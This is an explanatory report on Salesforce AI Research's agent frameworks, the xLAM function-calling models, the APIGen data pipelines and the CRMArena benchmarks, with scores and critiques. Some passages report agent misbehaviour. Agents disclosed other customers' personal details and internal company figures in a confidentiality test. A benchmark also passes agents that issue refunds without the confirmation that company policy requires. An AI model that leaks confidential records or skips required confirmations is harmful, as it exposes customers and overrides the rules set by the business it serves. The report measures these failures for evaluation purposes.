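# Salesforce AI Research's work on agents: xLAM, APIGen, CRMArena and Agentforce

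## The first agent frameworks, 2023 to early 2024

Salesforce AI Research is the research laboratory of Salesforce, which sells customer-relationship management (CRM) software, the programs and records that businesses use for sales, service and marketing. Silvio Savarese, the company's chief scientist, leads the laboratory, according to Salesforce's *A Global Voice in AI*. He, Caiming Xiong, Huan Wang and Shelby Heinecke co-wrote all five of its early agent papers (on BOLAA, Retroformer, AgentLite, AgentOhana and DEI). Salesforce has a commercial reason to develop agents. An employee who handles a complaint opens a record, looks up an order, checks a rule, changes a field and writes to the customer. Salesforce could sell software that does the same to the firms that already keep their records with it, and it now sells such software as Agentforce. In a job notice, *Research Scientist* (2026),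 the company also gives a scientific reason, which is that hard business applications sharpen the research questions.

### How an agent handles a request

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Most early designs build on the loop of thought, action and observation that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022).

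Suppose a service manager types "move case 4417 to the billing team". A program passes this request to the model together with a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model first writes a thought: the case needs a new owner, and the billing team's identifier is missing. Then it writes an action, a call to a function that looks up teams by name. The program runs the function and appends the result, the observation, to the model's text: the identifier is Q-07. On the second round the model notes that it has what it needs and writes this action:

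```json
{
  "name": "update_case_owner",
  "arguments": {
    "case_id": "4417",
    "new_owner_id": "Q-07"
  }
}
```

The program runs that call too, and the new observation is either a confirmation or an error, such as the manager lacking permission. The model then reports back or tries something else. Function calling is the step in the box, where the model outputs a function's name and arguments and a program runs the function.

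Yao and colleagues write the context at step $t$ as $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the observations and actions so far. The model draws its next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. ReAct enlarges the set of actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. A thought is an action from $L$ that lengthens the context for the next step but changes nothing outside the model.

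The benefit of ReAct's thoughts is less clear than its popularity suggests. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, adding thoughts to actions raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 25.7% to 27.4%, but reasoning without actions reached 29.4%. The look-ups did keep the model closer to the facts. In a hand-labelled sample, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and none of ReAct's failures. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later traced ReAct's success in planning tasks to worked examples that closely resembled the task, and found no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still describes the ReAct loop as a general paradigm.

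Developers can also change the model itself. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Two public tests recur in Salesforce's work. One is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which measures whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. The test checks the structure of a call instead of running every one, so it can cover thousands of functions. Its fourth version, from July 2025, bases 40% of the score on agentic tasks such as web search and memory, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*.

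The other test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), comes from the company Sierra. GPT-4 plays a customer who reveals a request bit by bit, while the agent under test consults a written company policy and calls functions on a database of orders or flights. A run succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent has told the customer the required facts. An agent can therefore pass even if it issues a refund without asking for confirmation, which the policy forbids. The test also measures reliability with pass^k, the estimated chance that $k$ runs of a task would all succeed. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, this is $\binom{c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, averaged over tasks. Six successes in eight runs give 75% for one run, 54% for two and zero for eight. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, and its pass^8 in retail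 was about 25%.

Those scores, and all the ones below, are out of date. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) ran recent models on a revised English τ-bench, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, scored 87.3% on airline tasks and 80.7% on retail. These scores treat runs with repeated empty or malformed replies as failures. The standard scoring discarded such runs, and counting them as failures lowered one small model's airline score from 93.3% to 28.7%.

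### Dividing the work: BOLAA and AgentLite

In the summer of 2023, researchers had not settled whether one agent should do a whole task. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *BOLAA*, built six agent designs and ran each on 15 language models in WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products. The agent must find and buy an item that matches an instruction, such as a request for an easy-to-carry camera tripod with quick release for under 130 dollars. The reward is the overlap between the attributes of the item it bought and those of the right one, averaged over 900 tasks.

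Five of the designs were single agents. The simplest received only written descriptions of its possible actions. The others added reasoning steps, worked examples, a plan made before the first action, or a combination of these. The sixth design, BOLAA, used a controller to manage several agents, each of which produced one type of action. In WebShop, one agent wrote search queries and another chose what to click. At every step, the controller picked an agent, sent it a message, turned the reply into an executable action and carried it out.

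BOLAA earned the highest reward with 11 of the 15 models. With gpt-3.5-turbo it scored 0.657, compared with 0.548 for the best single agent. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.517 under BOLAA, more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored in any single-agent design. Liu and colleagues say the split improved searches, but with gpt-3.5-turbo the search found the right item in about 39% of tasks under both ReAct and BOLAA, so that model's gain must have come from the clicks after the search.

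Half a year later, the laboratory's own results weakened the case for BOLAA. In *AgentOhana*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) reran the six designs on 200 WebShop tasks with some newer models. GPT-3.5-turbo still did best under BOLAA, but GPT-4 scored 0.795 as a single agent that planned first and 0.613 under BOLAA. Splitting the work among agents may have helped weaker models with what they could not manage in a single prompt. This cannot be checked on a second task, because Liu and colleagues did not try BOLAA on HotPotQA, where they found the search, look-up and answer steps too hard to separate.

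Liu, Yao and colleagues turned the design into AgentLite, a small library for researchers who want to try out new kinds of agent (*AgentLite*, 2024). Its core has 959 lines of code, compared with 248,650 for LangChain, a widely used alternative. Each agent has four parts: a module that assembles the prompt, a language model that answers it, a set of actions for carrying out the answer, and a memory that stores each action with its observation. AgentLite treats thinking as an action, so a developer can turn a plain agent into a ReAct agent by adding one line of code.

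A manager agent in AgentLite has other agents as its possible actions. It splits a task into parts and sends each part to an agent in a package that holds the instruction, the agent's name, the status and, later, the answer. The manager writes each new package only after it has seen the previous answer. In a demonstration program, one agent looked up what an object looks like and a second one painted it. Liu and colleagues used single agents on the two benchmarks they report, HotPotQA and WebShop, so they did not measure what a team adds. Salesforce has kept the idea of a manager agent, and its executives' predictions for 2026 include a primary "orchestrator" agent that directs smaller expert ones.

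### More attempts: Retroformer and DEI

A second model can also help by criticising the first. Reflexion, an earlier method from outside Salesforce, had a language model write a note on why an attempt failed and added it to the agent's prompt for the next try. The notes were often useless. In one case, an agent asked to name a spin-off of the television series Teen Titans answered with both the original and the spin-off, and the note only restated the steps that had failed.

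*Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) trained the note-writer, a smaller open model of 7 billion parameters that read each attempt and its score and wrote a note for the next attempt. The agent itself stayed fixed because it was GPT-3 or GPT-4, whose weights the researchers could not alter. Each note's rating was $G_{i+1} - G_i$, where $G_i$ was the return from attempt $i$ and $G_{i+1}$ was the return from the next attempt, made with the note in the prompt. Reinforcement learning pushed the small model towards notes with high ratings, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. After training, its note on the Teen Titans question pointed to the words "spinoff series".

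With GPT-3 as the agent, the success rates were these:

| Test | ReAct, no retries | Reflexion, 4 retries | Retroformer, 4 retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 questions) | 34% | 50% | 54% |
| AlfWorld (134 household tasks in a text game) | 63% | 84% | 100% |
| WebShop (100 tasks) | 33% | 35% | 36% |

Most of the gain on HotPotQA came from retrying with notes, even from an untrained note-writer. Training the note-writer raised accuracy by another four percentage points. Training mattered much more in AlfWorld. In WebShop, neither retrying nor training helped much, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the amount of exploration that shopping requires. The set-up is also generous, because an agent working on a real customer's account rarely gets four more tries at the same request and a score after each. Later researchers trained the acting model directly, as in *MUA-RL* (2025), which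 applies reinforcement learning to agents that use tools while they talk with a user.

DEI (Diversity Empowered Intelligence) gets its extra attempts from different agents. In *Diversity Empowers Intelligence*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) worked on software repair, where an agent receives a bug report from a real project and must write a patch that passes hidden tests. They noticed that agents with nearly equal scores fixed different bugs. Their committee, a language model (GPT-4o), reviews each candidate patch using the bug report, the relevant code, and the code before and after the change. It explains the problem, assesses whether the patch changes the right place and whether it conflicts with other code, and gives a score from 1 to 10. It does this ten times per patch, and DEI selects the patch with the highest average score.

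On the 300 bugs of SWE-Bench Lite, four open-source agents scored between 26.0% and 27.3% alone, and the committee's choices among their patches scored 34.3%. A larger experiment with ten agents shows how much the reviewer missed. The agents averaged 26.6%, the committee reached 35.7%, and a perfect chooser would have reached 54.3%. (The paper's introduction sets 54.3% beside 34.3%, but the lower figure belongs to the group of four.)

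Some of this gain comes from having several patches to choose from. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running each of three agents ten times and letting the committee choose among that agent's runs. Agentless and Aider gained 5.6 and 3.0 points over their own averages, less than the 9.1 points that ten different agents gained. Moatless gained 10.3. Variety therefore usually helped, but an erratic agent with a good reviewer gained just as much from repetition. With either approach, the user pays for several full attempts at every bug, plus the reviews.

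### AgentOhana and the shortage of training data

Nearly all the best results so far depended on closed models from other companies. In *xLAM*, a conference talk, the laboratory's researchers Zhu and Liu (2025) object that such models are slow and expensive, and that a customer can adapt them to new functions only by rewriting the prompt. An open model can be fine-tuned, but this requires records of agents at work, and in early 2024 these were scattered across research projects in incompatible formats. One project stored a whole attempt as a single string of text, while another stored prompts, outputs and observations separately, so users had to match them up.

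In AgentOhana, Zhang and colleagues converted records from ten sources into one JSON format. Each record holds the user's request, the name of the model that acted, a score where one exists, and a list of steps. Each step has an input (the prompt and the history so far), an output and the next observation. Developers could then mix the sources in controlled proportions during training.

The common format made the records easier to inspect, and many were poor, including some with good final scores. In one WebShop example, the agent clicked on something that was not there, produced an empty reply, then bought the right item and received full marks. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a language model read each attempt from start to finish and grade it from 0 to 5 for accuracy and efficiency. Of 167,918 records, 42,600 scored 4 or more. Filtering reduced Mind2Web, a collection of website tasks,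 from 23,378 records to 122. About 71% of the remaining records came from ToolBench, so the filtered collection was much less varied than its list of ten sources suggests.

Salesforce fine-tuned the open model Mixtral on this material to produce xLAM-v0.1, the first of its large action models, the company's term for language models trained mainly to choose and call functions. xLAM-v0.1 beat GPT-4 in five of the six agent designs on WebShop but lost to GPT-4 on HotPotQA. The WebShop result somewhat overstates the model's ability, since the training data included 2,063 WebShop records.

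The more serious problem was that a grading model only reads a record, and a function call can look right but fail when a program runs it. Later that year, in *xLAM*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public data and found calls to functions that did not exist, arguments of the wrong type, and argument values that appeared nowhere in the user's request. They wrote that most of the public datasets were static, narrow, generated by weak models and "not verified by execution". They also said AgentOhana's format was hard to extend to new environments. Their remedy was synthetic data from APIGen, a pipeline that runs the calls it generates and discards the ones that fail.

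## Training models to call functions: APIGen and xLAM, 2024 to 2025

### APIGen and its three checks

The pipeline in *APIGen* runs the calls it generates, so it needs functions that work. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) started with 16,464 web APIs (functions that a program calls over the internet) from an earlier collection, ToolBench. They removed those that had garbled documentation, took no arguments or failed a test call, which left 3,539. They then added 134 Python functions for mathematics, finance and similar jobs, bringing the total to 3,673.

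For each batch, the pipeline samples one or more of these functions, a few finished examples and a prompt template. A language model, the generator, uses them to write new requests together with the calls that would answer each one. Some templates ask for ambiguous or misspelt requests. The examples and templates also determine which of four types the generator writes:

- Simple: the model has one function available and must call it once.
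- Multiple: the model has several functions available and must pick the right one.
- Parallel: the model must call one function several times, for instance to get the weather in both Palo Alto and Paris.
- Parallel multiple: the model has several functions available and must make several calls.

Each example then goes through three checks. The format check rejects output that is not valid JSON or that uses a function or argument missing from the supplied list. The execution check runs the calls and rejects those that return an error. In the semantic check, a second language model reads the request, the calls and their results, and decides whether the calls fulfilled the request. If a request contains two questions and the calls answer only one, the example fails this check. The pipeline adds examples that pass all three checks to the pool it samples from for later batches.

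Liu and colleagues used four open models to generate 40,000 examples each. Of the examples from DeepSeek-Coder-33B, 4,311 failed the format check and 15,496 failed the execution check, leaving 20,193 that ran without an error. In the semantic check, a model judged that 6,424 of these, nearly a third, did the wrong thing. That left 13,769, or 34% of the original number. Of the examples from the much larger DeepSeek-V2-Chat, 33,659, or 84%, passed all three checks, and the semantic check removed only 6% of those that ran. The public dataset of about 60,000 examples combines these 33,659 with 26,384 from Mixtral-8x22B, the second-best generator.

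Three people inspected 600 of the released examples and found errors in 28, such as a wrong argument value or an unnecessary call. At that rate, the whole dataset has about 2,800 flawed examples. The filtering still helped. When Liu and colleagues put the examples rejected by the semantic and execution checks back into the training data, scores on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) fell, with a larger drop for the smaller of their two models.

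Those two models were fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-Coder. On 15 June 2024 the 7-billion-parameter version ranked sixth on BFCL with 85.65%, ahead of GPT-4o's 82.94%, while its base model ranked 45th with 40.41%. The 1-billion-parameter version ranked 24th with 74.41%. Part of the 45-point gain probably came from training on the same kinds of question as the test, though not on the test questions themselves. Liu and colleagues modelled their four request types on BFCL's categories. They also made 8,000 examples for a further BFCL category, in which no available function fits and the model should make no call. They made these by deleting a necessary function or parameter from finished examples.

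### The first xLAM family

APIGen covered only requests that a model can answer in one response. To train models that could also work through several steps, Salesforce still needed records like those AgentOhana had collected. In *xLAM*, Zhang and colleagues converted these to a new format with separate fields for the task instruction, the available functions, the required output format, worked examples, the user's request and the steps taken. A program could then alter one field without changing the others.

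Zhang and colleagues varied the training data in several ways. If the functions always appear in the same order, a model may learn their positions instead of using their descriptions, so the pipeline shuffled the functions, the details within each function and the sections of the prompt. It also varied the requested output among 15 formats, including JSON, XML and plain text. Language models reworded the instructions, and the researchers checked that a model could still produce the correct calls from the new wording.

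The separate fields also made cleaning easier. Simple rules caught the calls to missing functions and repaired most of the arguments of the wrong type. A language model compared each argument with the request and the earlier results to find invented values.

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on three versions of the data to measure the effect. Converting and varying the raw data raised the success rate by 2.3 percentage points on ToolBench's own test, 5.8 on WebShop and 18.3 on ToolQuery, a set of questions about weather, films and academic research. Cleaning added another 23.4 points on ToolQuery. ToolQuery has only 60 questions, so the two gains on it amount to about 11 and 14 more correct answers.

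A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *ActionStudio*, Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mixtral-8x22B on raw agent records, and its function-call accuracy on Salesforce's private CRM test fell from 65% to 44%. Fine-tuning on processed data instead raised accuracy to 75%. They used the ActionStudio toolkit, whose release gave other developers the conversion and training code that Salesforce had not fully published with AgentOhana and xLAM.

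The xLAM training mixture combined the cleaned agent records, the APIGen examples and general instruction data, with the general instruction data making up 20% to 30% of the mixture. For two small models that specialise in function calling, half the data came from APIGen. Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce the outputs in the data. Direct preference optimisation followed, using pairs of responses to the same prompt to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Weaker models supplied the rejected responses, and people checked a sample of them.

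Salesforce released five models. Their BFCL results on 3 September 2024, when the leaderboard was in its second version, were:

| Model | Parameters | Starting model | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-1b-fc-r | 1.35 billion | DeepSeek-Coder | 75.43% | 32 |
| xLAM-7b-fc-r | 6.91 billion | DeepSeek-Coder | 80.18% | 17 |
| xLAM-7b-r | 7.24 billion | Mistral | 80.33% | 14 |
| xLAM-8x7b-r | 46.7 billion | Mixtral | 83.38% | 6 |
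| xLAM-8x22b-r | 141 billion | Mixtral | 87.31% | 1 |

GPT-4 came second with 85.79%. It beat the largest xLAM on the structure of simple calls (78.8% against 72.8%) and, narrowly, on choosing among several functions. xLAM won mainly because it was better at making no call when no function fitted (75.0% against 61.4%) and at parallel calls that the test executed (92% against 82%). APIGen had supplied training examples for both, but the result reflects more than preparation for a known test, because the second version of BFCL added requests from real users that appeared only after Salesforce had trained the models.

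Whether GPT-4 or xLAM scored higher on ToolQuery depended on the prompt format. With the original prompts, GPT-4 answered 75.0% of the questions and the best xLAM models 68.3%. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompts in xLAM's own format, the largest xLAM model's score rose to 73.3% and GPT-4's fell to 56.6%.

### Conversations with a known right answer: APIGen-MT

For the first xLAM models, Salesforce assumed that a customer's request would contain everything the agent needed. Salesforce's *xLAM Enters Its Next Era* gives a counterexample, a request to cancel an order for a customer named Jane Doe. The agent still has to ask which order to cancel and whether she wants a refund. A model needs to train on whole conversations to learn this, and these are difficult to generate in a single pass because each turn depends on the results of earlier calls, so one mistake can make all the later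 turns wrong.

In *APIGen-MT*, Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025) fixed the right answer before generating the conversation. Their pipeline first produces a blueprint with an instruction for the customer, the correct function calls and the facts the agent must report. To find calls that belong together, it builds a network of functions, connecting function A to function B if B can use A's output and the company's policy allows both calls. A random walk through the network gives a plausible sequence of calls, and a language model writes a customer's request around it, using sampled records, policy rules and a description of the customer's personality.

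The pipeline runs the blueprint's calls in a simulated shop or airline and records how the database changes. Small test programs check for policy breaches, including those that arise only from a combination of calls, such as returning and cancelling the same order. Several language models then compare the request with the calls and the database change. Each model gives a 0 or a 1 for correctness, completeness, creativity, and whether the customer would get the information requested, and the majority decides each mark. If a blueprint fails, the generator receives a summary of the objections and tries again, up to three times for the shop and five for the airline. With this feedback, 70% of the blueprints passed, compared with 28% without it.

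The pipeline makes longer tasks by joining approved blueprints that share a customer personality. It checks the combined calls against the policy again, and the generator writes one request that covers them all.

The pipeline then simulates a conversation. One language model plays the customer. It is given the instruction but not the available functions, and it reveals the details gradually. GPT-4o plays the agent. The simulated customer can stray from its instruction, so it drafts four replies at each turn, scores them and sends the best. The pipeline keeps a conversation only if the final database matches the blueprint's end state and the agent has reported the required facts. About 67% of the simulations succeeded, and the conversations averaged seven function calls.

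τ-bench uses the same success rule, so conversations in which the agent skipped a required confirmation can enter the training data.

Prabhakar and colleagues trained five xLAM-2 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to reproduce the agent's side of these conversations. They started from Llama and Qwen models and added the earlier APIGen and agent data. These were the average success rates on τ-bench in April 2025:

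| Model | Retail | Airline | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 50.4% | 26.0% | 38.2% |
| xLAM-2, 70 billion | 67.1% | 45.2% | 56.2% |
| xLAM-2, 32 billion | 64.3% | 45.0% | 54.6% |
| xLAM-2, 8 billion | 58.2% | 35.2% | 46.7% |
| xLAM-2, 3 billion | 44.4% | 32.0% | 38.2% |
| xLAM-2, 1 billion | 22.5% | 21.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 62.8% | 43.0% | 52.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 71.5% | 48.8% | 60.1% |
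| o1 | 73.5% | 54.2% | 63.9% |

The largest xLAM-2 model beat GPT-4o after training on GPT-4o's conversations, partly because the pipeline had discarded the ones in which GPT-4o failed. Some of the lead also came from how the test simulated the customer. When Prabhakar and colleagues used the same four-draft method for the simulated customer, GPT-4o's retail score rose to 67.0% and xLAM-2's to 68.8%, which cut the gap from 4.3 points to 1.8.

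Reliability over repeated runs also improved. On airline tasks, the 70-billion-parameter model was slightly behind Claude on a single run but ahead when all five runs had to succeed (pass^5). It did worse than Claude on the longest tasks and needed more exchanges with the customer, because it asked for their details in stages.

On 3 April 2025, the two largest xLAM-2 models ranked first and second on version 3 of BFCL, with scores of 78.19% and 75.83%. The best GPT-4o entry scored 72.08%. The lead came from multi-turn tasks, where the largest xLAM-2 model scored 75.1% and GPT-4o scored 47.6%. On single-turn requests from real users, GPT-4o was ahead by 79.8% to 72.6%.

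### Do the skills carry over to new domains?

APIGen-MT took its 28 functions and its company policies from τ-bench. The pipeline generated its own tasks, but the models were trained in the same shop and airline settings that τ-bench uses. Their τ-bench scores therefore suggest how much a company could gain by training a model on a working copy of its own systems. The scores are weak evidence of how well the models would perform at a company whose functions and rules were not in their training data.

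BFCL is better evidence on that point because its multi-turn tasks use other functions, and the lead there is large. It is unclear how much of that lead came from the new conversations, because Prabhakar and colleagues mixed them with older data and did not report results for a model trained without them.

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), by other researchers, reported less favourable results. The 32-billion-parameter xLAM-2 completed 51.1% of the tasks, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model Salesforce trained to make it, completed 53.0%. Salesforce's training had improved results on tasks that need a single call (from 53.9% to 60.9%) but worsened them on ordinary conversation (from 82.8% to 69.9%). xLAM-2 finished more whole sessions than Qwen, 8.2% against 5.9%, but both rates are too low for either model to be much use to a customer with several requests.

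Nested calls, in which one call uses the result of another as an argument, were harder. In *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026), no xLAM model of up to 8 billion parameters got a single nested sequence fully right when the prompt contained one worked example. Two models from the rival ToolACE series also scored zero. The parallel calls in APIGen's data do not depend on one another, so they give a model little practice at nesting calls.

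The APIGen dataset still helps newer models, but unevenly. *ToolLoop* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 60,000 examples raised its overall score on ACEBench, another function-calling test, from 64.9% to 67.0%. The model's score on telling similar functions apart rose from 68% to 76%, but its score on tasks that required using a user profile fell from 64% to 54%, a worrying loss for customer service. ToolLoop's own method reached 72.1% overall with less than a fifth as many examples.

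However, training in one environment can also improve a model's performance in others. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), an agent trained with reinforcement learning on customer support in a single simulated company gained 7.4 points on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It also rose from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, whose tasks span 32 varied applications. The xLAM-2 models were instead trained to imitate successful conversations, which may be part of the reason their skills transferred less well, but nobody has compared the two methods using the same starting model and data.

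### The case for small models, and who may use them

Salesforce presented xLAM in September 2024 as cheaper, faster and often more accurate than much larger models, and promoted the 1-billion-parameter version for use on phones. In 2025 it added that speed matters in CRM because a sales representative updating a record cannot wait for a slow model. Neither announcement gives a measured cost or response time.

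The accuracy claim needs qualifying. On BFCL in September 2024, the smallest xLAM scored 75.43%, almost the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo's 75.41% in function-calling mode. Zhang and colleagues also say it beat Claude 3 Opus, but that is true only of Opus in function-calling mode, where it scored 61.9%. Opus scored 80.9% when the request for a call was part of an ordinary prompt. Larger xLAM models were generally more accurate than smaller ones. Specialised training made small models good at short, well-defined calls, and a company with many such calls could reasonably prefer one. The case for a small model is weaker in long conversations, where the 1-billion-parameter xLAM-2 failed nearly four in five τ-bench tasks.

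Most companies could not simply adopt these models. The weights are free to download, but the *xLAM-1b-fc-r* model card specifies a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use (CC-BY-NC-4.0), along with DeepSeek's terms. The *xLAM-8x7b-r* page lists the same Creative Commons licence. For the second family, the *xLAM-2-32b-fc-r* card restricts the release to research and adds Meta's terms for the Llama-based models.

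Salesforce also released about 5,000 APIGen-MT conversations. Sources disagree about the licence for the earlier 60,000 examples. Liu and colleagues give it as CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use, but SourcePulse's *xLAM by SalesforceAIResearch*, a third-party listing of the code repository, describes the datasets as non-commercial. It lists the code under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence.

Salesforce kept its strongest models for its own products. In September 2024 it said a "significantly more advanced, proprietary version" of xLAM was already powering Agentforce. In 2025, though, Salesforce described the xLAM-2 work as "currently a research effort" and said it was still building stronger xLAM models for use in its products. Salesforce did not specify in either statement how much of Agentforce ran on xLAM at the time.

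## How reliably agents do customer-relationship work, 2024 to 2026

The xLAM models' scores come from function calls in many fields and from conversations set in an invented shop and airline. In 2024 the laboratory built a benchmark, CRMArena, around the kinds of records Salesforce's customers keep, such as sales leads, quotes, support cases and call transcripts. It is a real Salesforce system filled with synthetic data for an invented company. It has 16 linked types of record and nine customer-service tasks (Lai, Yang and colleagues, *CRMWeaver*, 2025). One task is to find the states where cases were closed fastest in a given quarter. The agent receives each task in full in one message, and every task concerns service to consumers.

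### The design of CRMArena-Pro

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) added sales work, quote preparation, conversations with a simulated user and a confidentiality test. It used two invented companies, one selling to other businesses, with 29,101 records, and one selling to consumers, with 54,569. Language models wrote the records to fit the structure of Salesforce's products, and 21 hidden variables gave the data variety and underlying causes. Automated checks then screened the records for duplicates, malformed entries and implausible content.

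Each company has 100 queries for each of 19 tasks, which fall into four skills:

- Workflow execution (two tasks): choose the employee who should take a support case or a sales lead.
- Policy compliance (four tasks): decide whether a quote, a product configuration, a sales lead or an answer to a customer meets the company's rules.
- Textual reasoning (five tasks): find answers in knowledge articles, emails and call transcripts.
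- Database querying (eight tasks): retrieve records and calculate figures from them, such as how long each employee takes to handle a case.

Another 480 queries test confidentiality, which brings the total to 4,280.

In one routing query, a customer cannot open the online training modules for a product. The company's rule assigns the case to the employee who has closed the most cases about the most similar issue. Ties go to the employee with the most experience with the product, and any remaining ties go to the one with the lightest workload. The agent works in a ReAct loop and can search the data with SOQL, a query language similar to SQL, and SOSL, a keyword search. It must return the right employee's identifier.

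"Workflow execution" here means working out the right step without carrying it out, since the agent does not reassign the case. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a later Salesforce paper, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) likewise criticize CRM benchmarks in general for mostly grading answers instead of changes to records. CRMArena-Pro counts most answers as right only if they match the reference answer exactly, but it gives answers drawn from knowledge articles partial credit for the words they share with the reference.

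Twenty professionals who used Salesforce several times a day tried five tasks each and rated how realistic the system was. Huang and colleagues report that 66.7% of the experts found the business-to-business data realistic or very realistic, and that 62.3% said so of the consumer data. Each group had ten people, so these figures can't be shares of people and are probably shares of the ratings they gave to individual types of record.

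### Reading the 58% and the 35%

According to the paper's abstract, leading agents succeed about 58% of the time on single-turn tasks and about 35% of the time when they must converse. Both figures are scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they come from different companies' data. Gemini's success rate fell from 58.3% on single-turn tasks to 30.0% on multi-turn tasks for the consumer company, and from 54.1% to 35.1% for the business-to-business company.

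These are the success rates for six of the nine models, with averages calculated over all nine:

| Model | Business-to-business, single-turn | Business-to-business, multi-turn | Consumer, single-turn | Consumer, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1% | 35.1% | 58.3% | 30.0% |
| o1 | 47.5% | 32.5% | 49.5% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.9% | 30.1% | 46.7% | 23.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.6% | 23.7% | 37.5% | 14.9% |
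| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 19.7% | 29.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.3% | 19.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Average of all nine | 34.6% | 25.0% | 36.4% | 21.3% |

The agents averaged about 35% and 23%. The abstract's figures of 58% and 35% are easy to mistake for averages because it attributes them to "leading LLM agents", in the plural. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) repeat both figures in the abstract of the journal version, which has the same title.

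The overall score is also an average of the four skills, so the two routing tasks together count as much as the eight database tasks. This raises Gemini's overall score, because it scored 83.0% and 90.0% on single-turn routing but only about 35% on textual reasoning. If all 19 tasks counted equally, its overall single-turn scores would be about 51% for the business-to-business company and 55% for the consumer company.

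Agents score lower in conversation partly because of how the test withholds information. In a single-turn query, the message includes any company rule or definition that the agent needs. In a conversation, the simulated user holds that information and reveals it gradually, so an agent that must route a case has to ask the user for the company's routing policy. A real employer would more likely put such a rule in the agent's instructions. The multi-turn scores measure the useful skill of noticing that a rule is missing and asking for it, but they probably understate how well an agent would do in conversation if the company had supplied its rules beforehand.

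Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of Gemini's failures. In nine, the agent had not obtained all the information it needed, and in one the simulated user had given an irrelevant reply. Because the sample is small, the true share of failures involving missing information could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. Still, the better models generally asked more clarifying questions, which also suggests that missing information contributes to failure. The simulated user may cause more than one failure in 20, because a worked example in its prompt changes a question about the shortest handling time into one about the longest.

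### The confidentiality test

The 480 confidentiality queries are split equally among requests for three kinds of information: other customers' personal details and orders, internal figures such as the length of the sales cycle, and internal knowledge such as unpublished pricing rules. The right response is always to refuse, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had clearly done so.

With the standard prompt, no model refused more than 2.9% of the queries about the business-to-business company. Huang and colleagues then added explicit instructions to decline all three kinds of request. On single-turn queries, refusals rose to 62.9% for GPT-4o mini, 34.2% for GPT-4o, and 24.2% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1. Llama 4 Maverick refused only 1.7%.

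The near-zero default score is less alarming than it sounds because it partly measures how well a model guesses an unstated company policy. The standard prompt identified the user as a customer but didn't specify what customers were allowed to know. A model should keep a stranger's phone number private without being given a rule, but it does need a rule to withhold the average handling time, because answering that question is an ordinary task when an employee asks it. The default score combines both kinds of request.

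It also does not measure leaks, because the judge has instructions to count anything short of a clear refusal as a failure. That would include a reply from an agent that searched and found nothing.

Even when instructed in the prompt to refuse requests for confidential information, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model on the business tasks, failed to do so about three-quarters of the time. A company that deployed one of these models could not have relied on a prompt to keep its records private and would have had to limit which records the agent could read.

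Huang and colleagues say that the added instructions made agents worse at their tasks. They tested this on two customer-facing tasks: answering questions from knowledge articles and identifying which product or person a customer meant. The evidence is thin for single-turn queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 38.8% to 33.1% and GPT-4o from 12.2% to 9.5%, but the other seven models lost less than one percentage point, stayed level or improved. The decline was clearer in conversations, where seven of the nine models did worse and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 26.1% to 15.1%.

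### Newer scores

These results appeared in a journal in 2026, but all nine models date from 2025 or earlier. The newest scores on the benchmark appear to come from Lai and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba, in October 2025. They cover only single-turn tasks. Kimi K2, an open model, scored 54.3% on the business-to-business data and 55.8% on the consumer data, about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

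Lai and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. They generated questions by following random paths through linked records, much as APIGen-MT does with linked functions. They first trained the model to imitate GPT-4.1's successful attempts, then improved it through reinforcement learning. During a task, the model could also look up written guidelines from similar tasks that a stronger model had solved. Its score rose from 19.9% to 55.6% on the business-to-business data and from 20.3% to 57.1% on the consumer data.

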